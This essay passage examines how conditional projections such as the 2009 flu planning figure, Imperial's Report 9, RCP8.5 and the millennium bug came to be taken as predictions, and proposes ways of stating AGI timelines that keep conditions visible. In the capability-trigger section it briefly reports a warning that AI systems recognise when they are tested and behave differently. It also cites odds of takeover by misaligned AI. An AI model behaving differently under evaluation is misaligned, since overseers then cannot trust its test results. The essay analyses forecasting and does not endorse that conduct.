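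Hine found that Donaldson took great care to say that the figures were for planning and were not predictions, and that a number of journalists reported this properly. Even so, the impression spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. The Chief Medical Officer's Statistical Legacy Group (2010), which reviewed the use of data in the pandemic, also found that people frequently took planning assumptions for predictions "despite repeated warnings". In evidence reproduced on the blog flucrazy, Justin McCracken, who ran the Health Protection Agency, told MPs that officials had given the press both the best and the worst case, and that the press had concentrated on the worst.

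The number was also less reasonable than its name suggested. Planners had set each quantity at its own reasonable worst, and Hine pointed out that the combination became less likely with each quantity they added. For example, if a level of infection, a rate of serious illness and a death rate each have a one-in-ten chance of being reached, and the three are independent, the chance of reaching them all is one in a thousand. The UK's pre-pandemic plan had an even higher worst case of 750,000 deaths, which Hine says assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die.

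By the end of the first wave, the government's modellers had enough data to predict the second wave very accurately. Officials never used those forecasts publicly because they were still concentrating on the planning assumptions, so the public had no forecast to compare with the planning figures. Revised planning figures took weeks to gain approval and were sometimes out of date when they appeared.

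All three official reviews criticised the wording. Hine asked health departments to reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", and wanted the government to publish its scientists' forecasts regularly so that no single figure would be big news. The Statistical Legacy Group advised officials to stress the central estimate, because the extreme was one of the least likely outcomes. The Commons committee preferred "most probable scenarios". Its chair, Andrew Miller, said in UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) that people take a reasonable worst case to be "something that is likely to happen".

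That advice would have been hard to follow in July 2009. Many infected people had no symptoms or never saw a doctor, so nobody knew how many cases there were or what share were fatal. The Statistical Legacy Group accepted that scientists could not have put probabilities on different outcomes for a considerable time. It suggested experts at first describe in words what they thought likely, and give numbers later. A minister made a different defence in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)*, arguing that it was better to be honest about the worst case and have events turn out milder than to have them turn out much worse than predicted.

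The cost to the government's credibility is hard to measure. The Independent's *Billions wasted on swine flu pandemic that never came* shows the tone of the backlash. Doshi's *How should we plan for pandemics* argues that years of preparing for the worst had led officials to treat a mild outbreak as an unfolding disaster. The historian Mark Honigsbaum partly blames low flu vaccination in later years on public distrust left over from 2009. But he traces that distrust to needless spending and the World Health Organization's changing definition of a pandemic, so his account is weak evidence about the effect of the 65,000 figure.

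There is also evidence that the damage was limited. The government's own surveys found that people were consistently satisfied with the information they received. In *The Swine Flu Review*, Pennington accepts that worst-case figures reached the public as predictions but says nobody panicked. The response cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010), and Hine judged it "proportionate and effective". She considered the preparations good value because vaccination costs little compared with the lives it can save, which is the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule.

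### Imperial College's Report 9

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, was a member of the Statistical Legacy Group. On 16 March 2020 his own team published a projection that had the same problem. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), usually called Report 9, estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it.

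To get these figures, the team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of infected people would die. With no change in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. They didn't count the extra deaths once hospitals ran out of beds. They also modelled a milder response, in which sick people and their households stayed at home and the elderly avoided contact. This would roughly halve deaths, but hospitals would still be overwhelmed, so the team recommended much stricter measures.

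Just before giving the figure of 510,000 deaths, Ferguson and colleagues stated the condition it depended on, the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They had already written that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments didn't tell them to, so they had said in advance that they didn't expect that many deaths.

Some of the coverage kept the condition. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) said this many people could die if governments took no extreme action, and reported that the warning had quickly changed policy in both countries. A Healthcare Purchasing News headline said Covid-19 was predicted to infect 81% of Americans and cause 2.2 million deaths, but the article reproduced the condition, including the word "unlikely".

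Nine days after the report, with the country in lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. This figure assumed the response that was under way, whereas the earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no response. Some people still took the new number as a retreat from the old one. The fact-checkers at Truth or Fiction (2020) traced one such claim to a news report that had mentioned the restrictions.

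The lower figure deserves the criticism that Ferguson's critics usually direct at the higher one, because its condition came true and it was still much too low. The official Covid inquiry later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. That implies roughly 48,000 deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020.

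Nobody can observe how many people would have died without a response. The restrictions can't explain the whole gap between 510,000 and the actual death toll, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. The inquiry's estimate that 23,000 lives could have been saved also depends on an outcome nobody can observe. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports for GB News that the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The modelling came from Ferguson's team, which evidently still lacks credibility with some critics six years after Report 9. Heneghan and Jefferson are right that the 23,000 figure is an estimate, but that doesn't make it a bad one.

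Report 9 persuaded governments to act, which the reasonable worst case alone had not done. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Heather Hallett, found that all four UK governments knew up to 80% of the population could be infected, with heavy loss of life. They still did too little, and she called February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers had a worst case in front of them and failed to appreciate how serious the risk was, whereas in 2009 much of the public had mistaken a worst case for a prediction.

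### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Mostly journalists and the public dropped the condition from the flu figure and Report 9, but many scientists dropped it from the climate pathway RCP8.5 too.

RCP8.5 was the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011 so they could compare results. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi et al., 2011) documented the pathway, which assumes a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Göke and colleagues distinguish between predictive scenarios, which describe the most probable future, explorative ones, which investigate an imaginable future, and normative ones, which describe a desirable future. RCP8.5 was useful as an explorative scenario because strong warming makes the effects of greenhouse gases easier to detect in a model.

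Researchers then began to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", which makes it sound like the future we should expect unless governments act. Riahi and colleagues had used the phrase too. Studies of crop failure, flooding and heat often compared RCP8.5 with a pathway of strong emission cuts, and newspapers reported the RCP8.5 results as what would happen if the world carried on as it was.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked scientists to stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions pathway, as the most likely one. RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while they thought existing policies were leading to about 3°C. To follow it, the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. They didn't object to studying very high emissions,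 but they worried that if the worst case was presented as the most likely one, people might conclude that the problem was hopeless or that scientists were exaggerating.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, and that fossil fuel emissions were already lower than in RCP8.5. The difference in fossil fuel emissions matters because coal causes most of the pathway's later warming. Other defenders pointed out that thawing permafrost and weaker natural absorption of carbon could bring severe warming even if people emitted less. That is a good reason to model high concentrations of greenhouse gases,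 but it doesn't make the pathway's assumption about coal more likely.

Most of the field has since moved towards Hausfather and Peters's position. In its 2021 report, the IPCC said that recent changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which sets out the scenarios for the next round of climate models, van Vuuren and colleagues call the old highest emissions level implausible and set a lower maximum. They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

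Two of those reasons are partly successes. Governments adopted climate policies because of scientists' warnings, and subsidies helped make renewables cheap. According to Göke and colleagues, the cost of electricity fell by 89% for solar and 70% for wind in about ten years. Even forecasters who were trying to describe the most likely future missed this. The International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated new solar capacity in its yearly outlook, even as it raised its estimates. Göke and colleagues add that higher projections might have encouraged investors to build still more, so energy scenarios can change the future they describe. RCP8.5's creators can't be blamed for failing to foresee cheap solar power, but the huge expansion of coal was a weaker assumption from the start.

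In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of how government science had lost the public's trust. The order described the pathway's assumptions as highly unlikely and mentioned that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. The administration was already hostile to climate policy, but climate scientists' misuse of the label gave it an accurate criticism to make.

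### The millennium bug

For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, such as 99 for 1999. In 2000 many programs would read 00 as 1900 and might miscalculate ages, interest payments or expiry dates. Peter de Jager (1993) brought the problem to wide attention in *Doomsday 2000*, an article for the magazine *Computerworld*. He gave a conditional warning that programs would fail if nobody repaired them.

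Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the faults. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the danger had been invented or wildly exaggerated. Programmers who had worked for years on the repairs were accused of wasting the money.

Some of the faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had repaired properly got women's ages wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results for Down's syndrome risk. Martyn Thomas (2019), who had worked on the problem as a consultant, argued in *The millennium bug was real* that the repairs had prevented much worse.

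The economist John Quiggin (2005) disagreed in *The Y2K scare*, arguing that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare fared about as well as those that had spent heavily, and that it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that those who did little relied less on old computer systems and received software that suppliers had already corrected for their bigger customers.

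Both sides can be partly right, because they are often talking about different systems. A bank whose tests showed that its payments would fail had to repair them in advance, but a school with a few desktop computers could safely have waited. We therefore can't tell from the quiet New Year how much of the money was well spent.

Some forecasters had also gone beyond the conditional warning. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank's American investment arm, put the chance of a global recession caused by the bug at 70%. He made that forecast because he expected the repairs then under way to fall short, so he couldn't later claim that they had prevented the recession. A programmer who had said only that unrepaired payment systems would fail could fairly claim that the repairs had prevented those failures.

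### Two ways a condition can fail

Sometimes a projection's condition isn't met because people act on the warning. This shouldn't count against the source, since the warning was meant to prevent the harm. In other cases the condition was never likely, whatever anyone did. That may count against the source, depending on how it presented the condition.

| Projection | Condition | Why the outcome differed | What may count against the source |
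|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth*, standard run | No major change in how the world economy works | Too early to say | Loose wording about how long resources would last |
| 65,000 flu deaths | Several quantities all at their worst | The virus was mild | The misleading name and the slow revisions |
| 510,000 Covid-19 deaths | No restrictions and no change in behaviour | Both happened | Very little |
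| RCP8.5 | No climate policy and far more coal | Partly policy and cheap renewables, partly an unlikely assumption | The label "business as usual" |
| Millennium bug | Nobody repairs the software | Programmers repaired much of it | Forecasts of disaster that already allowed for the repairs |

A projection isn't flawed just because its assumption is unlikely. Ferguson and colleagues called their assumption unlikely, but ministers still needed to know what would happen if they did nothing. Climate scientists made a mistake when they called an extreme pathway "business as usual", because the phrase implies that the world will follow that pathway unless someone intervenes.

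People who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen also have an obvious motive to say that the warning worked, so that claim needs evidence. It is strongest when people took precautions on a large scale before the danger passed, and when places that did less suffered more. Sheffield's hospital computer is a small example of the second kind of evidence. Quiggin's comparison of countries is evidence against the claim, which is why the argument about the millennium bug has lasted so long. The claim is very weak for the 2009 flu. The UK vaccinated people and handed out antiviral drugs, but many infections were so mild that nobody recorded them, and the response can't explain most of the gap between 65,000 deaths and 457.

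## Ways of stating an AI date that keep the condition visible

In 2009 England's chief medical officer explained carefully that 65,000 flu deaths was a planning figure, but many people still heard it as a prediction. "65,000 deaths" made sense on its own, so people could repeat it without the explanation. "Assume AGI by 2030" has the same weakness, because "AGI by 2030" is still a complete claim without the word "assume".

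Some wordings are harder to shorten misleadingly. The table rewrites the sentence in six ways for a speaker with the invented timeline from the first section, who gives a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, considers 2030 the most likely single year, and has a median of 2033. The headlines are also invented, and each has at most eight words.

| Form | Rewritten sentence | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
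| Probability with the date | "There is about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and that is enough for us to prepare now." | One-in-three chance of AGI by 2030, researchers say |
| Mode and median | "The likeliest single year for AGI is 2030, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2033, and it could take until after 2045." | AGI most likely in 2030, researchers say |
| Several scenarios | "We tested our plan against AGI in 2030, AGI in 2040 and no AGI at all." | Plan covers AGI in 2030, 2040 or never |
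| Reason without a date | "AGI could come soon, and our preparations take years, so we have to start now." | AGI could come soon, so prepare, researchers say |
| Capability trigger | "We will bring in stricter safeguards when an AI can finish a software project of several weeks on its own, whatever the year." | AI lab promises stricter safeguards for stronger models |
| Statement about a passed date | "We give AGI by 2030 a one-in-three chance. If it hasn't come by then, trust our timeline a little less, but don't conclude that it never will." | Missing 2030 AGI date wouldn't disprove us: researchers |

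### A probability in the same sentence

Stating a probability lets listeners know how confident the speaker is, which saying "assume" does not. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told an American Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate all of AI research "any year now", and added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028". He thus made clear that the estimate was his own and not his team's.

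However, he left out a condition. In August his group had said that its forecasts assumed AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. In the same testimony he asked the government to slow the companies down. If Congress did so and 2028 ended without automated AI research, a critic could quote his 50% against him, and readers of the quote couldn't tell that the condition had failed. He could have prevented this by starting the sentence with "If nobody slows them down".

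Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, introduced Kokotajlo's testimony with his description of companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", rather than with the 50% or the year. Liu did report a date from another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Liu kept the word "could" when reporting Hobbhahn's statement that laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years.

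Some headlines that autumn also kept their qualifiers. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026), about Coxon's resignation, kept both the year and "could". Gioino's (2026) Fortune report on a New York City Council hearing, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, put a probability at the front of the headline. But "could" is only one word, and "more likely than not" makes the story more alarming, so an editor has more reason to keep them than "one-in-three", which makes it less alarming. Nobody has counted how often headlines keep each kind of qualifier.

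Listeners can also remember the number and forget what it referred to. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year at "maybe 20%". He counted collateral damage, such as a major war, as well as death and enslavement. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quoted this accurately, along with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. A few paragraphs later, Wennerberg imagined how people would behave if they believed in a "10-50% chance of human extinction next year".

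Neither researcher had given such an estimate. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year if the danger stays constant, and Shlegeris's 20% covered much more than extinction. Wennerberg was willing to assume that both men were sincere, and he had their exact words on the same page. A speaker therefore needs to keep the event, the period, the number and the date together.

The road-salting study is still the best experimental support for this form, although its participants practiced using the numbers, which nobody will get to do with AGI.

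### Giving both the mode and the median

AI 2027 used this form with little success. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a clarification that gave a year for their mode but not for their medians. They called the medians only "somewhat longer" and linked those words to a web page about right-skewed histograms. A hurried reporter would have found only one year in that paragraph, 2027, which is the one the newspapers used.

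Stating both years would have been better, but a reporter could still choose between them, and the earlier one makes the better headline. A speaker can avoid this by giving a range instead of the mode. On the invented timeline, there is a three-in-four chance that AGI first arrives between 2028 and 2045. The headline "AGI likely between 2028 and 2045, researchers say" is also eight words long, and nobody could use it to claim that the speaker had predicted 2030.

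It would also attract much less attention. Lifland told AXRP that people who speak vaguely are more likely to turn out right, but that a detailed account gives others specific hypotheses to test, even if each one is unlikely. Larsen (2026) makes a similar point about policy in *Plan A*, arguing that plans that try to fit many possible futures are hard to judge because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one of them. Naming a specific year can therefore improve the thinking behind a warning as well as its publicity.

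The range also doesn't show the 32% chance by 2030, which a planner needs to decide whether to prepare for that year. The mode doesn't show it either, so a speaker who has room for only one figure should usually give the probability by the planning date.

### Several futures at once

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 that differ in how capable AI has become and how people use it. In two, progress has slowed and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In another two, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the last, "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Fixing the year and varying the capability avoids much of the trouble with missed dates, because the question is what AI can do in 2030, not whether one event has happened by then.

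The Government Office for Science labels its scenarios thoroughly. It says that they are "not predictions", that the document is not a statement of policy, and that the real future will contain elements of each scenario. It also states the main condition, that the scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government. Climate scientists who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" should have labelled it as clearly.

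But the label covers only the scenarios. The document's key findings include forecasts, for example that AI systems will likely operate even more autonomously by 2030, and a journalist could correctly report that as a government prediction.

The office also declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. That position is defensible for an official body, but a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much "Take-Off" matters, and will have to guess whether its chance is 1% or 40%. The way the office built the original set in 2023 gives no support for assuming, as some readers may, that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance. Its staff and outside experts combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations, and cut these to 13. The experts then voted for the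 five that were most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely.

The Centre for Future Generations introduces its "Plateau" scenario with a question that is hard to mistake for a forecast: "What if AI runs out of steam, long before it runs out of scale?" In the paper version, the centre's own summary of the scenario begins without the "what if": "By 2026, models grow smarter but still fumble basic reasoning tasks". Quoted alone, that sentence would look like a failed prediction.

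In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific years as a weak signal, because they have no track record and depend heavily on their assumptions. They advise decision-makers to treat such predictions as tentative and to ask instead, "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, estimating how the outlook differs under each policy, because a minister who is told only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether a new law would change that chance. This advice is the reviewers' judgement, and they did not test whether officials who received forecasts in this form made better decisions.

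### AI 2040 and its branches

AI 2040 has one year in its title but several branches, which separate in 2029 and differ in what governments and companies choose to do. AI Futures Project contrasts its recommended Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond to superintelligence on the website's front page. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese AI consultancy, lists the odds that five of the AI 2040 authors gave for each plan and Lifland's estimates of how well each would work.

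| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and other countries agree to a slowdown that they can verify | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the extra time on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C | The leading company gives up some of its lead for safety | 10–20% | 40% |
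| D | The companies keep racing at almost full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years | Counted under "other" | Not estimated |

These are the kind of conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend, although Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures. They also support the claim that the scenario is a recommendation, since none of the five gave Plan A more than a 15% chance. But the odds are in a supplement, where few readers will see them.

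Someone who sees only the title "AI 2040" may conclude that the group now expects superintelligence in 2040. AI 2040 forecasts on its front page that AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Hamamoto explains that the default path uses 2030 because Larsen, who led the project, thought when it began that there were roughly even odds of AI research becoming fully automated by then. He was therefore much less certain than the phrase "in 2030, to be precise" suggests, and a critic scoring the default path in 2031 should treat it as a forecast of about 50%.

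One sentence explains the scenario's dates: "for purposes of writing a concrete scenario, we need a concrete timeline". The effects of adopting Plan A, however, are explicitly presented as predictions. The description written for search engines is less careful and calls the work "a detailed forecast and recommendation", so people who find it through a search may see "forecast" first.

Reporters mostly kept the label. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the plan a "prescription" and a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, but didn't mention the 2030 default. It also described AI 2027 as "predicting dire outcomes". This matches the AI 2040 site, where the authors write that they had "predicted" extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo repeated the disclaimer in a Lawfare interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, and Alexander called the scenario a "wish list"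 on Astral Codex Ten.

The label probably survived because it is short, the authors repeated it wherever they could, and a plan to delay something doesn't sound like a prophecy. Conditions were also favourable because Axios received the scenario before publication and interviewed its authors, and Alexander had helped to write it.

### Leaving out the date

The sentence "AGI could come soon, and our preparations take years" contains no date for listeners to misremember. The worried researcher advised colleagues to say something close to this in 2023. A campaigner for a pause in AI development has gone further and argued for talking much less about timelines. In the campaigner's view, a good policy should work whether AGI comes early or late, and giving dates encourages people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. A critic replied that many people who could act on the danger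 still don't believe AGI might come soon, and that careful forecasts have helped persuade some of them.

The reason depends on the timeline, but only weakly. Suppose a preparation takes three years and stays useful afterwards. If work starts in January 2027, it is ready by January 2030, and if work starts a year later, by January 2031. The delay matters only if AGI arrives in 2030, which has a 10% chance on the invented timeline. In the earlier example, preparing cost 1 and prevented a loss of 20, so waiting a year would add 2 to the expected loss and save 0.05, a year's interest on the cost at 5%.

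Waiting would therefore be worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in that one year were below 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Even someone who expects AGI around the middle of the century might put the chance higher. The best argument for delay is that people could learn something by waiting, such as a cheaper way to prepare, and the calculation leaves this out.

Nobody can test "soon". A speaker could repeat the sentence every year until 2060 without being wrong, and listeners who already suspect that AI warnings are unfalsifiable will notice. The second half of the sentence is testable, however. Sarma and colleagues write that governments would need years of legislative and administrative work to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining for sudden job losses, an estimate that an expert in public administration could dispute today. A speaker who says "it takes three years to train enough inspectors"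 has also made a claim that others can check, and it will still matter if AGI turns out to be far away.

### Capability triggers

A developer can tie its plans to an observable trigger instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on AI risk as a funder and researcher, popularised the term "if-then commitments" for this in 2024. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. Sarma and colleagues report that leading laboratories' safety frameworks now follow the same logic. Because the commitment sets no date, the developer would not have broken it if the capability took until 2045 to appear.

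A speaker can tell listeners what would change the speaker's behaviour. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans that assume a long timeline if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if more than half of AI research is automated.

People could disagree about whether either trigger has been met. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, with early signs of a rise to tasks lasting weeks. The first trigger may therefore be close, but the proposal doesn't specify a success rate, and models would reach the trigger sooner if they had to succeed half the time than if they had to succeed nine times in ten. As for the second, Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies.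 Whether that amounts to half of AI research depends on how much of the research is coding.

A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones. Kokotajlo warned the senators that making this judgement would get harder, because AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently.

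Tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which the best score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. Some such progress can come from training on the test's own questions, so a trigger tied to one benchmark might be met by a model that lacks the ability the trigger was supposed to detect. A threshold can also be too low. The Future Society's proposed limit of 10²³ operations would have produced a false alarm even though it included no date.

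Another reason Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" is that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would rather use triggers to prompt a reassessment than to commit governments to a particular response. That is realistic about governments, but it gives up much of the value of an if-then commitment. If a developer promises only to reassess when a model becomes dangerous, outsiders can't easily say that it broke its promise. A company can reasonably bind itself to specific safeguards, while a government may be able to promise only a public review by a fixed deadline.

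A trigger also can't replace preparation. If safeguards take three years to build and the capability becomes dangerous within months of crossing the threshold, a developer who waits for the trigger will be too late. A commitment to act at a trigger therefore has to be paired with a reason for starting work now that doesn't depend on a predicted date.

### Saying beforehand what a missed date would mean

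A speaker can also tell listeners in advance how to judge the forecast. Suppose the speaker who gives AGI a 32% chance by the end of 2030 has a rival who gives it 10%. A listener who trusts both equally should lower their trust in the speaker from 50% to 43% if 2030 ends without AGI. The speaker can publish that calculation in 2026, before it could look like an excuse for a missed forecast.

In a headline, though, the statement looks like an excuse made in advance. "Missing 2030 AGI date wouldn't disprove us" would confirm what many sceptics already believe. The statement therefore needs to include what would count against the speaker. For instance, the speaker might name the tasks AI should be able to do by the end of 2028 if the timeline is right, and promise to publish a later date if it can't do them.

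Kokotajlo ended his testimony with a test of this kind, although it was for the AI companies. If they really slow down, he said, the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI "will bend downwards". The same trend lines could help show whether his own 50% forecast should count. They wouldn't be enough alone, because progress might also slow if the research became harder. But he had also cited estimates that each company uses around half of its computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to a figure such as 10%. A large cut in that share would be good evidence that a slowdown was deliberate.

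Forecasters have known about this gap for some time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to rate research questions about AI forecasting. Only twelve finished, and their highest-rated topics included how to validate forecasts that are still partly unresolved and how to make forecasts guide action. No experiment has shown whether telling listeners in advance how to judge a missed date protects a speaker's credibility.

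### Whether careful wording sounds insincere

Most of these forms add words, and Wennerberg's essay is about how such words can make a warning less convincing. He asks why AI safety researchers have so much trouble persuading people that they mean what they say. He complains that Shlegeris buried the danger under "dry qualifiers", and that the AI Futures Project described a possible loss of control over superintelligence as "a very bad position". He thinks people who really expected a catastrophe would be distraught. Nobody doubts the sincerity of the protest group Stop AI, which puts "AI will kill us all" on its posters and whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

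The complaint fairly describes how many people react. Listeners judge sincerity partly by tone, and someone who discusses the end of the world calmly will seem odd. But Wennerberg's examples don't show that qualifiers are the cause. Hubinger's statement was short, with an exclamation mark and hardly any qualifiers, and Wennerberg still thought it sounded like "a fun little factoid". If both the short statement and the long one sound insincere, shorter sentences won't solve the problem.

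His evidence also consists only of his own impressions and an audience that laughed when he asked about existential risk at a talk by a critic of the technology industry. The experiments on wording suggest otherwise on one point, since an expert who gave a range of probabilities lost no more credibility than one who gave a single figure. But nobody expected those experts, who were discussing lava and floods, to be frightened.

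The posters' claim that "AI will kill us all" is a prediction without a condition. A researcher who repeated it while believing the chance is 20% would be misrepresenting that belief, and would have no defence if the danger passed. Researchers can show that they are serious by what they do, as Coxon did by resigning. His posts drew a huge audience even though they used "could".

A speaker can also describe the harm plainly and give specific odds, as in "I think there is a one-in-five chance that this goes badly enough to kill people I know." That sentence has only one qualifier and doesn't sound dry. Most of the caveats about models and definitions can go in a linked document, as long as the condition and the probability stay in the sentence people will quote.

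### Plans, testimony and interviews

The best way to state an AI date depends on how much of the statement the audience will read and what they will do afterwards. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is judgement.

| Setting | Suggested form | What researchers have tested | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plan | Probability by the planning date, capability triggers, and a rule for judging a missed date | In the road-salting experiment, a probability beside the advice improved decisions | That the same holds for AGI, and that triggers and advance rules protect trust |
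| Testimony to lawmakers | Condition, probability and date in one sentence, then a measure that is useful on any timeline | In surveys about Covid-19, playing down uncertainty could cost trust when a projection changed | That lawmakers will remember the probability, and that the condition will help if they act |
| Press interview | Reason without a date, and a probability only if the reporter asks for a year | Nothing directly | Nearly all of it, from a small number of headlines |

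A technical team has time to read several sentences, so its plan might say, "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, we think there is a 32% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Our tests must be ready by then. We will review the date every six months, and bring in stricter safeguards as soon as a model can complete nine in ten projects that take several weeks." Colleagues who disagree about the 32% can still agree on the work, as long as they think the chance is high enough to justify preparing.

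Lawmakers will hear a witness's forecast once and may quote it for years. The witness could say, "If nobody slows the companies down, I think there is a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2030. It takes three years to train the inspectors we would need, and they would be useful even if I am wrong about the date." The written testimony can include the full range of dates and the definition of AGI. Opponents may still quote only the year, but the witness can point to the public record, where the condition comes first.

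A speaker has the least control over how a date is reported in an interview. It is sensible to open by saying that AGI could come soon and that preparing takes years. If the reporter asks for a year, the speaker can answer "one chance in three by 2030" and include the odds in every sentence that mentions 2030. If the reporter insists on a single year, the median is safer than the mode, because the speaker can add that AGI is as likely to come after that year as before it.
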